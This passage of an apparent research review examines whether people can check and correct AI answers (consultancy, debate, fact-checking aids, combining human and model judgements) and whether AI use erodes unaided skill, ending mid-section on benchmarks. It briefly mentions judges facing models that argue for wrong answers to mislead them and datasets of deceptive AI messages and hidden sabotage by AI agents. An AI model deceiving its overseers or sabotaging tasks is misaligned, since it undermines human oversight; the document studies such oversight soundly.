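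For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they were not allowed to look anything up elsewhere.

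Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers. The published figures imply that they were right on about 82% of the questions the model got right and 37.5% of those it got wrong. Compared with copying, they therefore gained about nine points by correcting errors and lost about 13 by rejecting right answers.

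Even the 37.5% overstates how well participants caught errors. It represents 72 conversations, and in 20 of them the model switched to the right answer and argued for it. In another 12, the participant made a lucky slip, already knew the answer, broke the rules or learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 conversations, or about 21% of the questions the model had got wrong, in which participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from the model's replies. Looking for contradictions would probably not work on a model that is wrong but consistent.

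Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat, which was meant to reduce confirmation bias (the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs). These participants moved less towards the model's answer. They also corrected significantly more of its errors, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. They were 73% accurate overall, compared with 69% for the others, but the improvement from before the chat to after it did not differ significantly between the groups. Their probability estimates were less accurate, probably because the other group deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right.

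### Twenty minutes of research

A lack of time and outside sources could explain the poor result, so the second study gave participants more time and access to sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer and argument from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. The freelancers could use search engines but not AI chatbots. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

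The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it 74%. Both could have scored 75% in a few seconds by copying GPT-4's answers. Ten other people who had web search but never saw those answers also averaged 73%, though this group was small and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to it. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers.

The list may have failed because its suggestions were poor. Specialists judged that only about 40% of them would help a non-specialist. In the first wave of 67 participants, people with the list did slightly but significantly worse than people without it. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers added a $15 bonus for each right answer and changed the instructions.

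Participants gave a probability for each answer before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it and after their research. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was right, but also when it was wrong, even with the bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People may have counted support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion.

That is plausible, but the web may also be misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a large group do the same research without seeing the AI's answer. If the research still moved them towards the wrong answer, confirmation bias could not be the whole explanation.

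### Debate and what it has to beat

"AI safety via debate" (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two copies of a model argue for opposite answers while a judge decides between them. The hope is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, so a judge can reach the right answer even when they couldn't work it out alone.

Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) both tested debate with human judges. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges in both experiments did better with debate than with "consultancy", where a single expert argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants, and so became less accurate. Shi and colleagues, reviewing this work, add that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't.

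Judges who agreed more with the consultant became less accurate because the researchers made the model acting as consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agreed would score 50%, however good the model was. In "open consultancy", the model instead argues for its own answer, so a judge who always agrees scores as well as the model.

The choice between ordinary and open consultancy as the baseline can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and judges score 80% with debate. If judges score 60% with ordinary consultancy, debate appears to help a lot. But with open consultancy they could score 90% by always agreeing with the model, so debate would appear to make them less accurate.

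Both comparisons are useful because ordinary consultancy resembles supervising a model that may be trying to mislead its judge, while open consultancy resembles supervising an honest model that makes mistakes. In the first case, the judge can't safely rely on the model's record. A debate method that beats only ordinary consultancy may be a good defence against deception but a poor way to check everyday work. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern leading model.

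### Evidence without a verdict

Open consultancy gives the judge a conclusion and the reasons for it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested what happens when the judge sees only the evidence. Judges had to decide whether sentences from replies by Google's Gemini were accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict.

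The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences. They used its most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Human raters, who could search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

People could still improve on the AI if they checked only the sentences where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

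Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences, each with a separate group of about 70 people, and compared them with a group that had no help. Raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations, not the AI's verdict, were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. On the sentences that the AI had judged incorrectly, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unassisted raters. This was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

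Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, the best result of any group. But when the AI was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than raters with no help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Quotations may harm accuracy less because they can be accurate and useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

One of the nine groups saw a one-round debate, which presented two full sets of evidence and reasoning for opposite verdicts. The debate had no significant effect, whether the AI was right or wrong, and these raters were significantly less accurate overall than those who saw only evidence. They may have ignored the debate. They also could not see either side respond to the other in a single round, so the result provides little evidence about longer debates.

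### Practice changes the result

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence and used their majority verdict for the uncertain sentences. This raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. The true benefit of the evidence is probably smaller, because some of these raters had practised the task in the earlier experiments. In a later round with a more practised pool, unassisted people combined with the AI reached 90.3%, so practice may account for about half of the two-point gain. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they scored the combination, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy, although the combination also beat the AI at a range of other thresholds.

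In the later round, evidence no longer helped significantly. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters significantly worse than having no help. Evidence therefore seems to help beginners and do little harm to anyone, while a verdict seems to become more harmful as raters improve. A company that tested its raters only in their first week could easily choose the wrong interface.

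The freelancers in the previous study also received help with their research, but they saw the AI's verdict first and gained nothing from the help. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the two results suggest that withholding the verdict may be more useful than adding guidance on checking it.

Withholding the model's answer from the judge won't help if the judge can guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether a powerful model's claim to be aligned is true. That person already knows the model's answer, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is usually right about other things.

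### Beyond fact-checking

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried similar methods on nine datasets covering knowledge, factual questions, long passages and deception by AI systems, and compared people with GPT-5-mini. The main analysis excludes one dataset because the model got 98.3% of it right, which left people almost nothing to correct.

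On the remaining test items, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The researchers gave these people no help, but they could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so they weren't strictly unassisted. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items. The best rule for choosing between their answers, based on how confident each was, raised accuracy by 0.4 points to 69.3%. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

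They also helped people on the items where the model was least confident. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations, their accuracy on the 122 such test items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's first choice was right, but the 5.3-point rise where it was wrong was not statistically significant.

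Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance because people adopted the model's suggestion in 61% of the cases where it was wrong. But they were not measurably less accurate in those cases than people without suggestions. This is a good result for an assistant on its most difficult questions, and by the standard adopted earlier it is not a sign of drift. The suggestions also helped when the model was right.

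In a second kind of help, subtask delegation, the model broke each question into steps, answered those it had high confidence in and passed the rest to a person. On factual questions that required several look-ups, accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for people without help. On the deception tasks, every final answer was wrong. The model had broken down the subject of each conversation instead of the question of whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively, so people were answering questions that had nothing to do with deception. This comparison used few items from each dataset, but the cause of the failure is clear from the steps.

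### Eight safety datasets

Shi and colleagues ran a larger study with improved versions of both methods. Rishub Jain helped to lead all three projects, so they don't come from independent groups. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Three people rated each item without help, three with a list of candidate answers and three with subtasks. The study used the most common answer from each set of three.

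The candidate answers came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Raters saw them in random order and didn't know which one the model preferred. The subtasks came from Gemini 3 Flash, which filled in the steps it was confident about and left the others blank. Raters could edit anything it had filled in.

The table shows accuracy on the 3,163 items that the researchers kept for testing.

| Task (number of items) | People, no help | With candidate answers | With subtasks | Sonnet alone | Gemini alone |
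|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge (1,227) | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Whether a household robot should carry out a task (511) | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.1% | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Which of two replies a user preferred (412) | 46.1% | 50.2% | 44.7% | 53.4% | 48.8% |
| Deceptive messages from an AI (371) | 46.9% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 42.6% |
| Facts that require a web search (240) | 80.4% | 53.3% | 76.7% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
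| Reasoning puzzles (238) | 39.9% | 41.6% | 48.3% | 49.2% | 47.1% |
| Hidden sabotage by an AI agent (106) | about 61% | 66.0% | 71.7% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| Bias and fairness (58) | 37.9% | 69.0% | 72.4% | 84.5% | 72.4% |
| All | 64.6% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 67.0% | 64.9% |

Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, where people did badly alone and the models did well. Accuracy fell most when people saw candidate answers to questions that require a web search, probably because the assistant had to suggest answers without searching. Candidate answers lowered overall accuracy on the 3,957 items, but without the web-search dataset they would have raised it by about one point.

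It can't explain most of the drop in the correction rate when people saw candidate answers, because Sonnet made few errors on those questions when it could search. Subtasks had a similar effect. People's accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the items Gemini got right, but they corrected only 21.8% of its errors, compared with 36.2% without help.

People judged unsafe detailed plans for the household robot correctly 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers, and 84.9% with subtasks. With help, they were better at approving safe plans.

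### Why the help didn't help more

Seeing alternatives rarely helped people correct Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one 11% of the time on the deceptive messages and 16% on users' preferences. The order of the candidates can't explain this, because it was random. Sonnet may have written more convincing reasons for the answer it preferred, or the same features of a question may have misled both Sonnet and the raters.

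Subtasks were meant to draw on what raters knew, but often left them with nothing to add. On cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the steps, so raters mostly reviewed its work. The steps could also mislead raters when Gemini's own answer was right. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini answered correctly, but the three raters saw only its steps. Each started from a different fact Gemini had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director.

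Shi and colleagues may not have assigned raters at random, so the comparisons between people with and without help may be observational. Some groups were also very small. Only 11 people rated the robot tasks without help, so the apparent loss of accuracy on unsafe plans could partly reflect who those people were.

The study also can't show which kind of help is better, because the researchers could not afford to test both methods with both models. The advantage of subtasks over candidate answers may be an advantage of Gemini over Sonnet. It is also unclear what people were allowed to look up. The instructions for the robot tasks prohibited outside help, but the other instructions the researchers checked didn't mention whether web searches were allowed.

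The researchers caught two mistakes that show how easily such a study can go wrong. At first, the unassisted condition included older ratings, which gave one dataset about seven answers per question instead of three. A vote among more people is usually more accurate, so assistance appeared to reduce accuracy when it had not. On the cultural knowledge dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because people had formatted them differently, but almost none of the answers from people with subtasks. This produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks there.

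### Choosing between the human and the model

Another approach is to leave people unassisted and choose, item by item, whether to use their answer or the model's. Picking the correct answer whenever either source had it would raise accuracy over all 3,957 items from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. On the test items, the same ideal choice would reach 79.1% with Sonnet and people, but only 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini. People therefore seem to add more to Sonnet than a second model does, even though they are slightly less accurate than Sonnet on average.

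The rules that Shi and colleagues tested fell far short of this. One rule took the answer with the higher confidence, another used people's answers when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and a third used both confidence scores to predict who was right. They tested these rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Over the whole test set, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unassisted people gained about one point out of a possible 12.

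Using people's answers for a group of items improves accuracy only if people are more accurate than the model on that group. Jain and colleagues found such a group because their fact-checker's confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong, while people's accuracy fell less. On many of the safety tasks, the models gave wrong answers with high confidence. For 39 unsafe robot tasks that people had judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times the researchers asked, so the rule based on higher confidence kept its answer. With Gemini, the rule that used both scores chose the model's answer on every item and missed all 418 available human corrections.

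More elaborate methods did no better overall. The researchers tried reading a smaller model's internal activity for signs of error, and asking a language model to decide from the question alone who should answer it. Some methods were more accurate on particular datasets, but none consistently. Helping raters could also make it harder to choose who should answer. Raters given subtasks were more confident, so the higher-confidence rule selected them more often, but it was no more accurate than with unassisted raters.

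The 78% ceiling is also higher than any rule for choosing between the person's answer and the model's could reach, because it gives people credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model is right on 65.3% of two-option questions and the "person" tosses a coin. The coin will be right on half of the model's errors, so taking the correct answer whenever either one has it would score 82.7%, even though the coin adds no information. About half of the items in the study were two-way choices. When asked which reply a user preferred, people were right 46.1% of the time and Sonnet 53.4%, but an ideal choice between their answers scored 70.4%.

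Part of the gap between the rules and the ceiling is therefore luck, which no rule could predict. Researchers could estimate how much of the gap is luck by having a second group of people rate the same items. If the second group corrects the same errors as the first, people probably have information that the model lacks, and a better rule could use it.

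## Unaided reasoning after the AI is removed, and over longer use

Removal tests measure how well people answer alone after they lose access to the AI. A low score is hard to interpret, because people may have lost a skill, failed to learn one or stopped trying.

### Ten minutes with GPT-5

Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction arithmetic problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The instructions said that the AI would be unavailable for some problems but didn't say which. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. According to the project page, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

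The epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, writing as Health Nerd (2026), points out a serious flaw in this experiment in *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You “Lazy And Dumb”?* The researchers excluded people who got the opening problems wrong, but the AI group could use AI on those problems. As a result, they excluded 25% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so nearly all the weak performers they removed came from the control group. If the excluded controls would have solved 30% of the test problems, including them would lower the control group's score to about 62% and shrink the gap from 16 points to five.

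The second experiment, with 667 people, avoided this problem by giving everyone a pretest without AI. The control group also had a sidebar, with worked examples, and lost it when the AI group lost GPT-5. This time the AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%, so the AI group missed about one more problem for every five or six people. Given sampling error, the true gap could be from about 1 to 11 percentage points.

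The third experiment tested reading comprehension. After five practice questions with or without GPT-5, people worked on three questions alone. Among the 168 people analysed, the AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%. The AI group skipped 8% of the questions and the control group 1%.

### Lost ability or lost interest?

Skipped questions counted as wrong, but skipping explains only part of the difference in the second and third experiments, not nearly all of it, as Meyerowitz-Katz argues. On the reading questions that people attempted, accuracy was about 83% in the AI group and 90% in the control group, so skipping accounts for roughly half of the 13-point gap. In the second fractions experiment, it accounts for about a third of the six-point gap. Among people in that experiment who had solved all three pretest problems, the two groups skipped at similar rates (7% and 5%), but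 the AI group solved 78% of the test problems and the control group solved 85%.

His broader point about motivation is harder to answer. He compares the experiments to giving one group calculators and then taking them away, which would probably reduce that group's effort without harming anyone's brain. Participants who have lost interest may type a hasty wrong answer instead of skipping the problem. The instructions also told participants that their pay didn't depend on how many problems they got right. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which concerns effort more than ability.

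Meyerowitz-Katz also suspects that control participants had ChatGPT open in another window throughout, while the AI group didn't bother to open one. About a fifth of the control group would have had to cheat to produce the six-point gap, assuming that ChatGPT always gave them the right answer and nobody in the AI group used it during the test. That is possible, but the AI group did better during practice, which suggests that most controls weren't using AI. In the reading experiment, more than half of the control group would have had to cheat. The two groups scored similarly during practice on that task, which could mean that controls were using AI, but easy questions would have had the same effect.

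Even if the gap does reflect ability, the AI group may have had less practice rather than lost a skill. In both fractions experiments, one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also been a practice problem. The control group had worked it out themselves minutes earlier, while many in the AI group had presumably let GPT-5 do it. *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the decay, through disuse, of a skill a person already had, and ten minutes of disuse is unlikely to make people lose arithmetic they learned at school.

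In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they had used it mainly to get answers. These people did worst on the test and scored lower than they had on the pretest, while people who asked for hints showed no significant impairment. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in skill or motivation, and the three pretest problems were too few and too easy to rule this out.

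The researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts even an hour. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. Their warning about months or years of daily use is conjecture. The best estimate for fractions is a short-term loss of about six points, caused by some mixture of less practice and less effort.

### The same task with a less forthcoming assistant

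Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran a similar experiment with 704 adults. People practised ten fraction problems and then did six alone. Those who had practised with an ordinary assistant solved 62% of those six, which was not significantly different from the 65% solved by those who had practised without AI.

This doesn't refute the earlier result. With about 140 people in each group, the data are consistent with anything from an 11-point loss to a five-point gain. Unlike Liu and colleagues' GPT-5, the assistant gave only guidance unless people explicitly asked for the answer, and fewer than 40% ever did. The researchers also told participants beforehand that they would be tested without AI, and showed everyone the correct solution after each practice problem.

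Other groups in the experiment received a short comment after each problem on how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. They asked for fewer complete answers and solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60% for AI users who got no comments. The researchers assigned the comments at random, so this is better evidence that how people use AI affects what they can do afterwards than any comparison of people who chose their own way of using it. The evidence is still only moderate, because the 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. Offering more points to people who used less help did not improve their test scores.

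### Learning something new with AI

Several experiments have tested how using AI affects what people learn. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave school mathematics students an unrestricted chatbot, a tutor designed to guide them without giving away the answer, or no AI. According to the summary in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), the unrestricted chatbot raised scores during practice but lowered them on a later exam without AI, compared with students who had never had it. The guiding tutor largely avoided this drop. Maier and colleagues add that students with the unrestricted chatbot didn't notice they had done worse, and that even the guiding tutor left students no better off than having no AI.

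Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some programmers access to AI while they learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI learned less. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) report in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* that they were weaker at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, which are the skills a programmer needs to check AI-written code. Because the library was new to them, they had failed to gain these skills with it rather than lost skills they already had. Programmers who kept thinking the problems through while using AI learned more, but they too had chosen to work that way.

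*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether people learn less when an AI gives away more of the answer. In the experiment, 132 adults solved puzzles in which clues determine the order of six objects. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. The AI was always right. In one group, each request for help revealed the position of one object, and in another it revealed three. People could ask once per puzzle and lost a fifth of a point if they did.

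The experiment measured performance as correctly placed objects per minute. People who could see three positions did better while they had the AI, and afterwards they did about as well as people who had never had it. People who could see only one position gained nothing from the AI and did somewhat worse afterwards. That decline would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the result needs repeating. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that weaker help protects learning. Seeing a single position may interrupt people's reasoning without saving them much work.

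The same paper compares heavy users with people who started at a similar level but never asked for help. Heavy users later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while the others placed 4.99 correctly and took 78 seconds. This comparison is much weaker than the randomized one because two people can start with equal scores and one can still find the next 20 minutes harder. That person will both ask for more help and do worse later.

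In the August follow-up, Wu, Belem and colleagues varied the price of help for 124 people. When help was cheap, people asked for it about twice as often. Once the AI was removed, accuracy was the same in every group, but people who had been in the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who never had AI. The slower times look more like weaker skill than lost effort, because people who had stopped trying would probably have been fast and wrong. A likely reason they kept trying is that they earned a bonus for correct answers, unlike the participants in Liu and colleagues' study.

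Every group in the follow-up also improved. The number of correct objects per minute rose by 1.95 without AI and by 1.32 with cheap AI help, so the AI users' gain was about a third smaller. The statistical evidence for this difference is also weak.

### What people say to the assistant

Two studies from October 2026 looked at whether people's conversations with an AI predict how well they later do without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with a coach built on GPT-5.5. The researchers gave the coach the best move each turn, and it revealed the move if asked. Participants then played two similar positions alone.

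People who more often explained their thinking to the coach did better alone (a correlation of 0.36), while those who more often asked for the solution did worse (−0.22). While the coach was available, however, asking for the solution was associated with better scores (0.38), and explaining one's thinking was not associated with scores. Judging these players by their assisted games would therefore have favored the habit associated with doing worse alone. An earlier study of 139 people playing Connect Four also linked thinking aloud with better unassisted play.

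The researchers didn't assign anyone to think aloud, so these correlations can't show that thinking aloud helps. A person who finds the game interesting may talk about it more and learn more from it. Li and colleagues adjusted for people's self-rated skill and the first move they made before they had the coach. But those measures hardly predicted performance even among people who never had AI, so adjusting for them could not remove much of the difference in ability.

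Li and colleagues also compared the AI users with 100 people who played all three positions alone. On average, the AI users did no better or worse on the unassisted positions. Those who had thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages finished with 1.78 more discs than the no-AI average, which Li and colleagues interpret as a gain over unassisted play. But this compares the most thoughtful AI users with the whole no-AI group, whose most thoughtful members may also have beaten its average.

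Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied 153 students in a university course on mathematical proof. They randomly gave some students early access to a chatbot and to a second tool that commented on proofs the students had already attempted. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points but did not significantly change scores on the next exam, which students took without AI.

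Once everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a 3.02-point lower exam score, after adjusting for earlier scores and self-confidence. Use of the other tool had no such association. This evidence doesn't justify Chen and colleagues' recommendation against using a chatbot as a tutor, because students who are falling behind ask for more help, and one earlier exam doesn't measure every reason they struggle. The randomized comparison found no harm on the exam, but it couldn't separate the effects of the two tools because students received them together. Students could also use other AI for homework, so those given later access were not necessarily working without AI.

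A larger set of conversations provides weaker evidence against direct answers. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, classified 14,637 replies to 203 students by how directly they helped. Adding this classification to students' past results and their own messages did little to improve predictions of their results on three later exams. But more than 95% of the replies either explained or solved the problem, so there were relatively few replies with less direct help to compare them with.

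### Errors that outlast the AI

People may also carry an AI's particular mistakes into their later work. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute report three experiments in which people did a simulated medical classification task with or without a biased AI. After the AI was removed, the people who had used it kept making the same errors it had made.

Lost effort can't easily explain this result, because careless people make mistakes of every kind and these people's mistakes matched the AI's. Absorbing the AI's bias is also a different problem from weaker learning, because more practice of the same kind could make it worse. It is especially serious for people who judge AI output, since someone who has absorbed a model's bias will approve biased answers even when reviewing them without help. However, the task was artificial, and the experiments don't show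 how long such a bias would last in an experienced doctor.

### Weeks instead of minutes

The few longer studies disagree. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes an experiment in which students trained at a game. Those who could use AI whenever they wanted learned less, and the difference persisted weeks after training ended. By contrast, *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues, 2025) had 30 adults do reasoning and language tasks in eight sessions over four weeks, half of them with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users did the tasks more efficiently, and the two groups' scores on standard ability tests changed by similar amounts. But with 15 people per group, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and eight sessions are unlikely to change anyone's general ability much.

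Benefits can also fade. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), an experiment in three countries, the advantage people gained from a chatbot had shrunk a week later. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, people checked claims with AI over several weeks. Their accuracy before they got help in each session didn't detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI declined from week to week.

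In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm repeatedly. They recommend measuring a "skilling effect" by comparing people who lose an AI they have been using with people who never had it.

### The endoscopists

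The best-known evidence of skill loss at work comes from doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after several centres introduced a system that highlights suspicious growths. Experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the system was introduced and 22.4% after (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026). The comparison covered 795 procedures before and 648 after (*When AI performs, what remains?*, 2026).

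The comparison uses the doctors' own earlier procedures to estimate how they would have performed in the later period if AI had never been introduced. This works only if nothing else changed, but according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Two related measures, including the number of adenomas found per procedure, did not fall significantly. If every procedure were independent, the true fall could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 points. The real uncertainty is greater because only 19 doctors performed all the procedures.

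The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument. That figure would have helped to show whether doctors had lost skill or were making less effort. Doctors who are used to a machine marking growths may look less carefully without it, which a reminder could fix quickly, but those who no longer recognise a flat adenoma need retraining.

The fall is large enough to take seriously and would harm patients whichever explanation is right, but it isn't yet good evidence that AI erodes expertise. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better test, in which teams receive a tool in random order and researchers regularly measure how well the teams detect errors without it. Teams still waiting for the tool would provide a comparison over the same months.

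### Usage records and surveys

Records of real conversations cover far more people than any experiment, but they include no unassisted group for comparison. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over value judgements and decisions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations and were more common when the subject was personal, such as relationships.

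In place of the missing comparison, this analysis uses an AI classifier's estimate of how a person exercising their own judgement would behave. The records show what someone typed, but not what they had already considered or what they did next. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to a partner may be avoiding a decision or may have spent a week making it. The analysis is useful for finding where to run experiments, so the researchers describe what they measured as a potential for harm.

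In a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), many people in office and professional jobs reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. Respondents had to estimate how hard they would have thought without the AI, and the experiments described earlier give little reason to trust such estimates. Less effort may also be appropriate for some tasks, such as reformatting a table.

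Gerlich (2025) instead compared heavier and lighter users of AI tools, and found that the heavier users scored lower on critical thinking. The lighter users serve as an estimate of how the heavier users would have scored without AI, but the two groups may also differ in age, education or occupation, and people who dislike effortful thinking may be more drawn to AI. Consistent with this, people in Maier and colleagues' experiment who said they enjoyed thinking asked for fewer complete answers.

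### When it makes sense not to learn

People have always stopped practising skills that tools made unnecessary. Suppose that learning a task takes ten hours, and that someone who can't do it loses an hour each time the AI is unavailable. Unless they expect that to happen more than ten times, they are right not to learn the task, even though they will score low on a removal test.

Lacking a skill matters more if people need it to learn something else, as children need fractions for algebra, or to notice when the AI is wrong. In the second case, they need the skill even if they can always use the AI. Lacking it may also harm other people. A reviewer who no longer learns to read code saves time, but the software's users bear the risk of the errors she misses.

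Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing the test. If people had merely stopped trying, paying them for right answers should restore most of their performance. If their skills were rusty, a short refresher should restore those skills faster than it teaches new ones. If they had been sensibly saving effort, telling them at the start that they will have to work alone should give them a reason to learn, and they should ask the AI for fewer answers.

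The students who trained at a game wanted to beat human opponents, so they had a reason to learn. In interviews reported by Knowledge at Wharton, they said they understood that overusing the AI would hurt their learning, but they still asked it for help when they reached a difficult position.

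## How human tests and benchmarks complete each other

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so testers would save a lot of time and money if benchmark scores predicted the results. Two teams have checked whether they do by giving models, on their own, the same questions or cases that they gave to people using those models.

### Do benchmark scores predict results with people?

Chang and colleagues built ChatBench from 396 questions in MMLU, the exam benchmark that Bowman and colleagues had used. The questions covered mathematics from elementary school to college, physics and moral judgement. In the main study, 650 people each answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They earned ten cents for each right answer. The researchers also tested each model on every question 50 times without a user.

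GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points when the models were tested without users. Its lead shrank to nine points among people who went straight to the AI and to five among people who first answered alone. The benchmark identified the better model but greatly overestimated how much difference it would make to users.

The benchmark also poorly predicted which questions people would get right. Across questions, a model's accuracy on its own correlated with its users' accuracy at about 0.45, which accounts for only a fifth of the variation. Chang and colleagues calculate that sampling error would have left a correlation of at least 0.88, so it can't explain the low figure. Adding people's unassisted accuracy raised the correlation only to 0.63 for people who went straight to the AI and 0.55 for those who answered first.

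The benchmark's format also matters. Many leaderboards make the model reply with a single letter, which stops it from working through a problem. Scores in that format differed from users' accuracy by an average of 21 points. Letting the models reply freely cut the difference to 10 points, at almost no cost. But the 25-point gap and the 0.45 correlation both come from the free-reply version, so a better format only partly fixes the mismatch between benchmark scores and users' accuracy.

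Most of the remaining mismatch seems to come from what people type. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern of a benchmark, with the person copying the question almost exactly, getting an answer and submitting it. The researchers also examined more than 300 conversations in which people using GPT-4o got a question wrong that the model always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36% of them. In the others it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or left out a fact the calculation needed.

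Conversation sometimes helped as well. People occasionally reached the right answer on questions that a model almost never got right alone. In nearly half of those conversations, the model gave the right answer, apparently because the person had phrased the question differently. People also corrected some errors themselves, especially Llama's. Users with GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%, while users with Llama did worse on 39% and better on 44%. Vague questions reduced the accuracy of the stronger model more, and people's own knowledge helped the weaker one more, so the gap between the two models narrowed.

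Both models date from 2024. A current model would probably answer nearly all of these questions correctly on its own, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish between leading models. Newer models may also be better at asking for a missing fact, so the size of the mismatch today is unknown.

### Exam scores and the medical trial

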